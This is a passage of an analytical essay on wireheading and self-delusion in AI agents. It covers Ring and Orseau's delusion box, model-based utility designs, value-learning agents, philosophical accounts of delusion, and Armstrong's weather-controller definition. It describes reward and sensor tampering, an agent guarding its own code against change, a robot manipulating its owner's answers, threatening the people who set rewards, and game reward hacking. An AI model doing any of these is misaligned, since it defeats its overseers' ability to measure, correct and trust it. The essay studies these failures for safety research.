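Ring and Orseau claim only that the knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it might still use it occasionally. Their argument concerns an unusual version of the agent, which predicts the results of its actions from full knowledge of the true environment but still calculates its utility from the original probabilities. They expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions*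 that the arguments are incomplete as proofs despite their formal style. The reinforcement learner's threshold follows from its assumptions by simple algebra, but the argument about the knowledge-seeker is less rigorous.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the world to the delusion box if the box cannot produce truly random output. If the box could toss coins, the agent could not predict what its own program would show it, and might find the coin tosses as attractive as the world. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), this type of agent works badly in random environments even without a box, because noise distracts it from finding out which environment it is in. A later variant values the information it gains about the environment instead of the unpredictability of what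 it observes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the two agents agree when every candidate environment is deterministic, so the difference matters only when there is some noise.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. But most people who build a machine want it to do something besides learn. A knowledge-seeking robot would study the dirt on the floor but have no reason to remove it. Hibbard similarly objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialised for the variety of agents people will want, and adds that such an agent could still take harmful actions in pursuit of knowledge.

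### What the agents can still see

At least one of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement learner, can still observe the world accurately. It needs to change only r_t and can leave õ_t alone, so it can receive a perfect score together with an accurate photograph of a filthy floor. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information.

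The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker both replace their real observations with false ones. If the goal-seeker's success is judged from photographs, it has to replace those. The prediction-seeker has to replace anything that might surprise it, which in a complicated world means nearly everything. Ring and Orseau thought these two agents more closely resembled human drug users.

The delusion box therefore allows two of the cleaning robot's tricks. The reinforcement learner can use it much like an edit to the stored score, leaving the camera's images accurate, while the goal-seeker uses it like a picture held in front of the lens. The name "delusion box" fits the second use better, because a reinforcement learner with an unaltered view of the room need not believe anything false about it.

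Whether an agent can still see matters more once something can harm it. In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the reinforcement learner either keeps its original code or becomes a simpleton whose box always reports zero. As long as its code is intact, the best reinforcement learner gets a reward of 1, and if its code changes it gets nothing. Its utility is now the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code:

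r_t = 1 if and only if the agent's code is unchanged

An agent that no longer pursues its assigned task may still have a strong reason to monitor the world for threats to its code and its delusion box. It can detect those threats because it has left the rest of its observations unaltered. An owner who expects a wireheaded agent to be passive could therefore be badly wrong.

The blind agents have to choose between safety and the box. The goal-seeker might first find somewhere safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box for long enough to pass its test. If reaching its goal without the box is dangerous, it might use the box sooner. The prediction-seeker faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to live longer, but getting that information means making errors, which lower its utility.

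### Is the box a machine version of the rat's lever?

In 2012 Hibbard wrote that the box, in a sense, formalises wireheading. In a 2013 note, he compared a reinforcement learner using the box to the rat pressing its lever, and wrote that Ring and Orseau had shown that reinforcement learners will choose to wirehead.

The current rewards the rat without changing what it sees of the cage, much as the reinforcement learner can raise r_t while leaving õ_t alone. The rat repeats an action that it has found rewarding, whereas the agent calculates in advance what the box will do for it. But both use an action that does nothing else useful to produce the signal that guides them, so "wireheading" seems a fair name for what the reinforcement learner does.

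Hibbard thought the delusion box was a natural way to extend the word "wireheading" to agents without a reward signal, because the box fits the reinforcement learner so well. The analogy with Olds and Milner's rats is less exact for these agents. A goal-seeker uses the box to replace what it sees. In a matching experiment, a rat would project a film of food onto the wall of its cage, and Olds and Milner did nothing like that. Someone could still reasonably define wireheading to cover both kinds of behaviour, since in each the agent raises its own utility by interfering with its inputs, but the rat experiment doesn't support that definition.

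Other writers divide the subject differently. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Ring and Orseau for the claim that a reinforcement learner may "wirehead" its own reward function, and contrasts such a learner with an agent whose utility function values states of affairs. Everitt (2018) lists wireheading and delusion boxes as separate problems. Hibbard notes in a later book that people sometimes also use "wireheading" for a different case, in which an AI corrupts whatever generates its rewards. An agent could do that without a delusion box, for instance by changing the people whose judgements it uses to measure success.

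### Agents that value a modelled world

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker uses the delusion box partly because its goal test depends only on observations. A full history also contains the agent's actions. If the robot programs the box to show a clean floor and then sees one, the history records both events, and a utility function defined over the full history can distinguish this from cleaning.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that make use of this freedom. His observation-utility maximiser replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U(h) over the whole history of interaction. The designers may not know which function to write down, so he also described an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. It has a pool of candidates and learns how much weight to give each one:

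u(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

This agent treats its observations as evidence about what it should value. If a reward arrives after the agent has programmed the box to send it, the reward is not evidence that the agent did anything valuable, and a sensible P(U | h) will give it no weight. But the formula alone does not prevent the agent from using the box, because the sum of rewards is also a function of the history. An observation-utility maximiser with that sum as its U is an ordinary reinforcement learner and will use the box. The protection depends on which functions the designers put in the pool and on the rule for weighing them.

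Hibbard suggested a way to write a function that refers to the world. The agent first learns a model of its environment, q, from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of the modelled world:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the world's hidden states, such as the number of dirt patches at each step, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given everything the agent has done and seen. Suppose a robot knows there are ten patches on the floor and programs the box to show a clean floor. The robot's model includes the box, so the robot attributes the clean picture to the box and still estimates ten patches.

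Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them as he wrote, but based on his model of the house, he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and fairly happy. Their happiness mattered to him. He knows that films are make-believe, so he doesn't use what he sees in them to update his beliefs about the dogs. He gave a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now.

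He tested the design on two small worlds with a built-in delusion box. One contains something like a switch, which the agent can observe directly as long as the box is off. The switch takes a random setting and keeps it for four steps before taking another. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly names the next setting and 0 each time it is wrong. If it watches the switch, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other:

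(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

If the agent keeps the delusion box on, it can show itself any setting it likes, but it has to guess the real one every time and earns 0.5 on average, so it does better without the box. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes and can only infer from the variables it does observe. It declines the box there too, because false observations would make that inference unreliable.

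### What these designs depend on

Hibbard's agents avoid the box because they need information, but they don't always need it. The agent with the switch could look once every four steps, when the setting changes, and use the box for the other three without losing or gaining anything. Hibbard notes that, more generally, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world can predict everything, so it no longer places any extra value on observing. He answers that the universe is not deterministic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. That gives the agent a reason to keep observing, but only the things its utility depends on.

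The designers also have to describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. In the example with the unobserved variable, they tell the agent to match "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent then finds that variable in its model after a period of training. If there were no such variable, or two, the instruction would fail. "John Smith is healthy" is much harder, because the agent must find both John Smith and his health in a model that no human designed. Hibbard accepts that his method will not work in arbitrary environments, but he thinks it should work in the physical world, where designers know enough to write descriptions that will match something.

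Even a matching description depends on the accuracy of the model. Hibbard's example is an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. He argues from this that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in ways much simpler than wireheading. That may be true of large errors, but a small error about the box would be enough to bring back the original problem. If the robot's model assumed that the box passed images through unaltered, the robot would count a forged picture as evidence of a clean floor. It would have no motive to forge one deliberately, but it might wrongly learn that sending a certain command was a quick way to clean the room.

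Hibbard also considered whether an agent might replace its model-based utility function with one that favours the box. He proved that it will not if the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The first condition excludes the situation in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper. His claim that model-based agents decline the box rests on two examples rather than a proof for a general class of agents.

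Some of the underlying mathematics came much later, when Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI to general utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Orseau's earlier work had hinted at such a class without developing it rigorously. Some of the programs an AIXI-style agent considers stop producing observations. A reward-maximiser can stop adding up rewards there, but an agent that values whole histories needs either a utility for a history that breaks off, as if the agent had died, or a rule for choosing when it has no idea what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, which roughly means one whose value is nearly settled by a long enough beginning of the history. Their result makes such agents well defined, but designers still have to choose the function.

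An agent that learns its values has a further opportunity to cheat, because it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when this is a problem for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Suppose the cleaning robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants a spotless floor or a quiet house. It can achieve only 0.4 of the possible utility from the floor, but all of the utility from quiet, by standing still. If it asks the owner openly, it can expect

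0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

If the robot can get the owner to answer "quiet" by asking at three in the morning, and its learning rule accepts the answer at face value, it can expect 1. The robot has not tampered with its camera or microphone, and the owner really did say "quiet". A learning rule that considered when and why the robot asked would remove the advantage, but the designers would have to anticipate this strategy before the robot found it.

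## The experience machine and the pornography viewer: does delusion require belief against the evidence?

Ring and Orseau named their device a delusion box, and other writers have since used "self-delusion" for any agent that falsifies its own inputs. Tim Tyler thought this was the wrong word.

Set out in steps, his argument in the 2012 LessWrong discussion was:

1. A delusion is a belief held with conviction despite evidence to the contrary.
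2. People can manipulate their own senses, as the pornography viewer does, without having any such belief.
3. So "delusion" is the wrong name for manipulating one's own senses.

The second step is hard to dispute, since a viewer who believed there were people in the room would behave very differently. But Tyler put pornography in the same category as the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, whose users do have false beliefs.

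### A user who forgets the tank

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate people's brains to give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their heads. People would choose two years of experiences from a library, spend two years in the tank, and then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. While inside, they would think everything was really happening. In a 1989 version, they also forget that they entered, so that knowing about the machine can't spoil their pleasure.

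Nozick asked whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and that this showed something else does matter to them. He argued that people want to do things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality that other people didn't make. In the 1989 text he wrote that we want to be connected to reality and "not to live in a delusion".

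The user is sure that they are writing a novel, but they are not. Whether they believe this despite the evidence depends on whose evidence counts. An attendant beside the tank can see that there is no novel, but everything the user sees and hears supports the belief, and the machine has removed the one memory that would count against it. If Tyler's definition refers to the believer's own evidence, the user is not deluded either, although Nozick used the word.

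The machine could also provide its experiences without making people forget that they had plugged in. In the LessWrong discussion, David Pearce brought up Felipe De Brigard's "inverted" version of the thought experiment, which asks whether people who learned that they were already in the machine would want to leave. Pearce wondered how far people refuse to plug in just because they prefer the life they are used to. Someone who learned the truth and stayed would have the same experiences with no false belief about their source, much like the pornography viewer.

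Nozick could still object that this person was not writing a novel or making friends. He wrote that the connection to reality is what has value, "not simply having within ourselves true beliefs". So false belief is only part of what he thought was wrong with the machine, and the word "delusion" leaves out the rest.

### Clinical definitions

Tyler's definition resembles one that psychiatrists use. In the glossary of DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, a delusion is a false belief "based on incorrect inference about external reality". The person holds it firmly despite obvious evidence against it and disagreement from almost everyone else, and other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept it. Bortolotti (2013) started from this definition in *Delusions in the DSM 5* when she asked what the fifth edition had changed.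 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), the glossary stayed the same, but the section on schizophrenia now describes delusions as "fixed beliefs" that conflicting evidence does not change, and no longer calls them false.

Tyler's definition doesn't mention falsehood either, which puts it closer to the newer wording. This is probably an advantage, because someone can have the delusion that their spouse is unfaithful when the spouse really is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this belief as a delusion because the person would resist any evidence against it.

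The encyclopedia also quotes five questions that the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart raised about the glossary:

- Could a true belief be a delusion if the person had no good reason for it?
- Do delusions have to be beliefs?
- Do they all have to be based on inference?
- Do they have to be about external reality? "I have no bodily organs" is not.
- Could a whole community share one?

The last question also arises for the experience machine. Nozick imagined everyone floating in the same tank and sharing an illusion. If the glossary's clause about culture is a strict requirement, nobody in the tank is deluded, because everyone they know agrees with them. Nozick thought the shared tank might be less objectionable than a solitary one, but he still objected to it.

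Some writers doubt that any definition of this kind can work. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1913 that it would be "superficial and wrong" to define delusions only as false beliefs that nobody can correct. *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, by Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett, distinguishes criteria about knowledge, such as whether a belief is true or justified, from psychological ones, such as whether it disrupts the person's life. Harm is not a reliable test either. In the Stanford entry's example, someone who has believed for years that they are a famous television broadcaster may become depressed or suicidal when they accept that they have been ill.

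None of this makes the pornography viewer deluded. Watching pornography may harm some people, but the psychological criteria require a belief to cause the harm, and the viewer doesn't have a belief of the right kind. Someone who says pornography is as good as sex is making a value judgement. Under the DSM glossary, a value judgement counts as a delusion only if it is too extreme to be credible.

### Imagining something and thinking one believes it

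Tyler also assumed that delusions are beliefs. Most psychologists and psychiatrists agree, but the philosopher Gregory Currie has argued that they are imaginings which people mistake for beliefs. He and Jon Jureidini pointed out that delusions often fit badly with the person's other beliefs. People with the Capgras delusion think that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet some are friendly or even flirtatious with the supposed impostor. One woman said in a single interview that her husband had died and been cremated four years earlier, and that he was a patient in her hospital.

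Other people act on their delusions in earnest. One man believed that he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He tried to attack it with an axe, then to shoot it, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds. This is hard to describe as imagination. Defenders of the usual view add that ordinary beliefs can also be inconsistent and resistant to evidence, so these faults don't show that delusions aren't beliefs.

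If Currie is right, a deluded person imagines something and mistakenly thinks that they believe it. Pornography viewers may well imagine that they are with a partner, but they know that they are imagining. Tyler's definition would have to change, but he would still be right that pornography is not a delusion.

### Reasonable beliefs about strange experiences

The definition's requirement that a delusion go against the evidence is harder to defend. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that people with delusions reason normally about abnormal experiences. In the Capgras delusion, for instance, the body responds less than usual to familiar faces. A woman sees a man who looks exactly like her father but feels none of the usual familiarity, so she concludes that he is an impostor. On Maher's account, her belief reasonably explains a very odd experience, and it is not obvious that she holds it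 against her evidence.

Whether her conclusion is reasonable depends on how likely it was to begin with. In Bayesian terms:

odds after the experience = odds before × P(experience | impostor) / P(experience | father)

Suppose she starts with odds of one in a million that the man is an impostor, and that the missing feeling is a thousand times as likely if he is one. The odds rise only to one in a thousand, so she should still think he is her father. Coltheart and colleagues argued in 2010 that the impostor hypothesis explains the experience well enough to outweigh its low initial probability. With these numbers, that would require the missing feeling to be more than a million times as likely if he is an impostor. Ryan McKay replied that, in general, adopting such a hypothesis is rational only if it was very probable to start with, and that some delusions plainly were not.

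Maher's account has two further problems. Some people have the same kind of brain damage, and presumably the same experiences, without developing the delusion, so many researchers add a second factor, such as a fault in how the person evaluates hypotheses. And even if the woman's first guess was reasonable, she may go on believing it after seeing plenty of evidence that the man is her father.

The user of the experience machine fits Maher's account much better than the woman does. Her belief rests on one missing feeling and goes against everything she knows about her father. The machine gives its user a complete and consistent set of experiences with no counterevidence, so the user can reason perfectly well and still be wrong about nearly everything.

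That doesn't settle whether the user is deluded. Maher was trying to explain the delusions that psychiatrists see. If every reasonable belief based on bad input were a delusion, anyone who trusted a broken thermometer would be deluded, but most people would call that person merely mistaken.

### Three robots

Whether an agent is deluded depends on how it uses its evidence, as three versions of the cleaning robot illustrate. The floor is dirty, and each robot starts out 10% confident that it is clean. When nothing blocks the camera, it shows a clean floor 99% of the time if the floor is clean and 1% of the time if it is dirty.

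- The knowing robot holds a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens and remembers doing so. The camera would now send a clean picture whatever the floor was like, so the robot learns nothing from it and stays 10% confident.
- The trusting robot does the same thing but loses its record of having done it, like Nozick's user. It takes the picture as evidence about the floor. Its odds go from 1:9 to 99:9, which makes it about 92% confident that the floor is clean. A second picture would raise this to 99.9%, if the robot assumed that errors in the two pictures were independent.
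- The stubborn robot leaves the camera alone and sees a dirty floor. It should now be about 0.1% confident that the floor is clean. Instead it is 99% confident, and further pictures make no difference.

| Account of delusion | Knowing robot | Trusting robot | Stubborn robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler's definition | Not deluded | Not deluded | Deluded |
| DSM glossary, leaving culture aside | Not deluded | Not deluded, because its inference is sound | Deluded |
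| "Fixed beliefs" in DSM-5 | Not deluded | Depends on how it responds to new evidence | Deluded |
| Currie's mistaken imaginings | Not deluded | Not deluded | Possibly deluded |
| Maher's explanation | Does not apply | Fits | Does not fit |
| "Deluded" in the sense of deceived | Not deceived | Deceived | Deceived only if something misled it |

To apply the DSM-5 wording to the trusting robot, someone would have to take the picture away and let it see the floor. If the robot then changed its belief, the belief was not fixed. The stubborn robot is only "possibly" deluded on Currie's view because its failure to respond to evidence might mean that it has no real belief about the floor. One test is whether it acts as if the floor were clean, for instance by going back to its charger.

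All three agents that use Ring and Orseau's delusion box belong in the same category as the knowing robot, because each keeps a record of the program it sent to the box.

Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker blind themselves, which is a better description than delusion. A blind agent lacks information about the room but need not believe anything false about it. None of their agents can be the stubborn robot, because they all discard any hypothesis that conflicts with what they have observed. They can't become the trusting robot either, because they never forget. A real robot has limited memory, and could change from knowing to trusting if it overwrote its record of covering the camera.

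The difference matters to an owner who wants to fix the robot. The trusting robot is wrong about the floor but would respond to better evidence, so a second camera would probably correct it. The knowing robot already thinks the floor is dirty, and if it values clean pictures it will cover the second camera too.

### Choosing the evidence one will later believe

What some of these agents do is closer to self-deception than to clinical delusion. On the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people deceive themselves when their motives bias how they look for or treat evidence. For example, someone who fears they are ill might read only reassuring articles. They may come to believe they are well, and this belief may fit everything they have read. Like the knowing robot, they began with some idea of what they were avoiding, but they ended up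 more like the trusting one.

Donald Davidson's more demanding account requires the self-deceiver to hold two contradictory beliefs, one of which causes the other. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described a possible case, a woman known as FD who claimed she could walk and clap her hands although a stroke had paralysed her left side. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that she also suspected the truth, and that this disturbed her and led her to believe her arm was healthy. Patients like her often avoid tasks that need both arms when failure would have serious consequences, which suggests they have some awareness of the paralysis. But the stroke may also have damaged her ability to detect the paralysis, in which case she did not suspect anything.

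Anja, who started the LessWrong discussion, wondered whether confirmation bias and rationalisation were weak forms of wireheading. Another contributor answered that they were good examples of weak delusion boxes, making people happier without stopping them from surviving and having children.

Self-deceivers usually want to believe something, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents want to receive rewards, pass tests or predict correctly, and gain nothing from believing that the floor is clean. An agent has a motive for self-deception only if its utility depends on its own later beliefs.

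Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent like this. Like Dewey's agent, it has to learn its utility function, and it uses rewards as the evidence. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of then observing reward r. C(u | s, r) is the probability the agent then assigns to u being the true utility function.

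Suppose the agent is playing chess and thinks a certain position is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If it reaches the position honestly, it expects a reward of 1 half the time, and the value is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Now suppose the agent reaches an equally uncertain position and also fixes its sensor to report 1. It is certain to see a reward of 1 and will then be certain that the position is worth 1. This option's value is therefore 1, so the agent prefers to fix the sensor. When it chooses, it can predict that the report will be 1 whatever the position is worth, but it still calculates the option's value from the belief that the report will produce. This is very close to Mele's self-deception, because the agent picks the evidence that it will later believe.

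Everitt and Hutter's solution uses the agent's two ways of predicting a reward. B predicts what the sensor will report. C predicts what the true utility function would give, averaged over the agent's uncertainty. Fixing the sensor makes B(r = 1 | s) equal to 1 while C(r = 1 | s) is still ½. They allow the agent to take an action only if the two agree for every reward in every state that might result. It follows that

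Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

so the agent can't expect its own action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. They explain this with milk. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell me whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. A "self-deluding action" would be to look in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of my eyes.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the reward drops out of the value function and the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensor. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. The proof assumes that at least one permitted action always exists. Designers must also give the agent beliefs C that agree with B whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly.

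Their terminology has little to do with belief, however. They write the observed reward as

r = d_s(ř)

where ř is the reward that the evaluator sends and d_s is the "self-delusion function". A state is "non-delusional" if d_s leaves the reward unchanged. This describes the sensor. An agent in a delusional state can predict its false reward with complete accuracy, so it may have no delusions in Tyler's sense. Everitt and Hutter also remark that a reinforcement learner would enter Nozick's machine and an agent that values states of the world would not. This seems right, but the reinforcement learner would have no need to forget that it had entered.

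### Who is being deceived?

A defender of the word "delusion" could reply to Tyler that "to delude" also means to deceive. People use it this way about wireheading. In the LessWrong discussion *Why no wireheading*, a commenter imagined an implant that would make him delight in his knowledge, beauty and charisma even if he had none, and called such pleasures "a lie, a delusion". Nozick seems to have meant something similar. He compared the machine to a life in which friends only pretend to admire someone's work and an apparently faithful partner has secret affairs. Such a person has been deceived, though they may have drawn sensible conclusions from what they saw.

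This reply works for Nozick's user and the trusting robot, who end up with false beliefs, but not for the knowing robot. At most, one could say that the knowing robot deceives its counting program, which has no beliefs. The metaphor is harmless, and the function d_s gives it an exact meaning, but readers who haven't seen the definition will expect the robot to be confused.

Anja told Tyler that "self-delusion" might be better than his term, "pornography problem", although she liked "utility counterfeiting" for the wider category. "Self-delusion" makes clear that the agent is responsible, and it avoids the argument over whether pornography gives its viewers real utility. But it suggests self-deception, and an agent can falsify its inputs without deceiving itself. Hibbard uses "self-delude" and "wirehead" for the same choice within a few lines, so for him "self-delude" implies nothing extra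 about belief.

Tyler is therefore right that "delusion" is a bad name for the whole category, although his definition is open to dispute. In his examples, the pornography viewer knows what is going on, but the user of the experience machine does not. "Falsifying one's own inputs" describes both and leaves open what the agent believes.

### Other delusions in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning also use "delusion" for failures in which nobody tampers with anything. One is "delusional bias" in Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. The agent updates an estimate by adding the reward it has just received to the estimated value of the best-looking action in the next state. When there are too many states to store estimates for each, the agent calculates them from a formula with adjustable parameters. Changing the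 parameters to favour one action may change the agent's choices in other states. According to *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), delusional bias arises when the agent bases its estimates on sequences of actions that no single policy it can represent would take.

*ConQUR* (2020) gives an example from Lu and colleagues (2018) in which the best possible policy takes the second action in every state, but the agent's formula can't represent that policy. The best policy it can represent takes the first action in one state and the second in another, and earns 0.5. Q-learning settles on the first action in both and earns 0.3. The agent's observations and rewards are accurate throughout, but it values its actions by assuming future choices that its formula can't combine in one policy.

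A related problem affects agents that plan by imagining a state and trying to reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) describes agents that pursue states they can't reach, and proposes an evaluator that rejects these targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this behaviour "delusional planning". It compares the agent's target generator to the brain's system for forming beliefs, and the evaluator to the brain's system for evaluating them. Adding the evaluator substantially reduced the behaviour in several types of agent. The comparison resembles two-factor accounts of clinical delusion, since in both an odd idea does harm when nothing rejects it.

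Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, took the term "delusion" directly from psychiatry. They define it as a wrong answer that a language model gives with more confidence than its average for correct answers. The models they tested were less likely to decline questions that produced delusions than questions that produced other errors. The models also tended to repeat their delusions when asked to reconsider, and fine-tuning removed delusions less easily than other errors.

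How common the delusions are depends heavily on how one measures confidence. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a set of trivia questions. Delusions made up 21% of its errors when they measured confidence by the probability of the generated text, and 78% when they used one way of asking the model to state its confidence. The threshold for counting an error as a delusion is also fairly low. If a model were exactly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, with its confidence spread evenly around the average, half of its errors would count.

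It is also unclear whether the model believes anything against its evidence. Xu and colleagues found that delusions became more common when the training data consistently repeated the same error. A model that learned from such data resembles the trusting robot. Asking it to reconsider gives it no new evidence, so its belief may not be fixed even if it repeats the answer. Giving it documents that contradict the answer is a better test. Xu and colleagues report that looking up outside sources can reduce delusions but does not eliminate them.

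The technical sense closest to Tyler's definition comes from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which uses "self-delusion" for what happens when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In the paper's hypothetical example, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The model takes its own earlier sentence about cheeseburgers as evidence of what is on the menu.

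They work through the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict the expert. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which breaks the link between where the prize is and which box the model opens:

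P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

The mistake can survive contrary evidence. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time, and a quick look into the box identifies what is inside 80% of the time. The model opens box 1 and sees what looks like a frog. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability is

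0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2

The deluded model has seen something that looks like a frog and still thinks it has probably found the prize. This belief at least goes against the evidence, and it results from an "incorrect inference about external reality", as the DSM glossary requires.

Everitt and Hutter also co-wrote this paper, so both have used "self-delusion" in two different senses. In 2016 it meant that an agent had altered its reward sensor, perhaps understanding exactly what it was doing. In 2021 it meant that a model had drawn a false conclusion from its own behaviour, without altering its sensors. Treating actions as interventions corrects the second problem but not the first. As Ortega and colleagues note, reinforcement learning ordinarily treats actions as choices from outside the probability model, so it already avoids the mistake with the boxes. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner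 also treats actions this way, and it still uses the delusion box.

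## A weather controller and its barometers: wireheading defined by the true goal

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can understand exactly what it has done to its reward, so a false belief cannot explain why its behaviour is a failure. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought the behaviour was a failure relative to a goal somebody had in mind. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), he imagined an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. He listed ways it might earn the reward and asked which people would call wireheading.

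### From the reward counter to the whole atmosphere

| What the AI does | Real air pressure | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Unchanged | Clearly wireheading |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | Unchanged | Clearly wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire | Unchanged | Clearly wireheading |
| Takes over the world's barometers and sets them to record highs | Unchanged | Clearly wireheading |
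| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Higher inside the domes | Clearly wireheading |
| Makes the domes bigger until they merge | Higher over a growing area | No clear answer at some sizes |
| Builds one dome around the planet and pumps in air | Higher everywhere | Not wireheading |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Higher everywhere | Not wireheading |

The small domes are the most instructive of the clear cases. The barometers correctly measure the high pressure of the air around them, but their readings no longer indicate anything about the rest of the atmosphere.

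Adding carbon dioxide raises the pressure everywhere, because air pressure at the ground comes from the weight of the gas overhead. Raising it by 1% would take about 15 times as much carbon dioxide as the air holds now. The designers presumably wanted higher pressure because it tends to bring better weather, but they would get a much hotter planet. Armstrong calls this a failure to give the AI the right goal, but the AI has actually raised the pressure rather than just manipulating a measurement.

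By Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads relative to an implicit goal G if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that people meant to measure G, instead of moving towards G, and the channel then stops measuring G. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. For example, if the world had 10,000 barometers, each under a dome holding a cubic metre of air, the domes would contain less than a trillionth of the atmosphere. Armstrong does not say how large that fraction can get before the channel stops being narrow. He thinks the merging domes show that any definition will have ambiguous cases.

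One reader objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, only tiny ones or a single enormous one. That may be true of an AI that pursues a simple goal without limits, but an AI with a limited supply of glass might stop at any size. Another reader pointed out that an AI whose goal was high pressure near every barometer could destroy all but one and drop the last into the core of Jupiter. This is wireheading by Armstrong's definition, even though the pressure around the surviving barometer would be extremely high.

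Armstrong contrasted his approach with definitions that he called "prescriptivist", some of them his own. These start with a causal diagram, which for the weather controller might be

air pressure → barometer → wire → counter

and stipulate that the agent wireheads if it changes the counter without changing the air pressure. He accepted that such definitions are correct as far as they go, but they cover only what is in the diagram. This one has no people in it, so nobody could use it to classify a threat against them. It is also unclear about the domes, since the air pressure at each barometer does change. On Armstrong's definition, nobody has to name the channel in advance. They ask afterwards whether some part of the set-up is usefully described as a narrow measurement channel, which makes the definition more flexible but leaves more to judgement.

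Armstrong's judgment of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, depends on what he takes the true goal to be. The agent got points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to keep circling the same few targets without finishing the race. The Next Web (2021) compared this to a rat with an electrode in its brain and reported that some AI researchers call it wireheading. Armstrong thought it probably wasn't, because steering around and hitting targets is what the agent was supposed to do, and there is little else in the game. He would be more willing to use the word if an agent raised its score by going in circles in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, population and amenities. One could reasonably object that the boat was supposed to finish the race, and that how much else the game contains is irrelevant.

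Armstrong also did not count teaching to the test as wireheading. The school aims at the test results, but it gets them by drilling pupils and having them memorise facts, which teachers would do anyway.

### True utility and substitute utility

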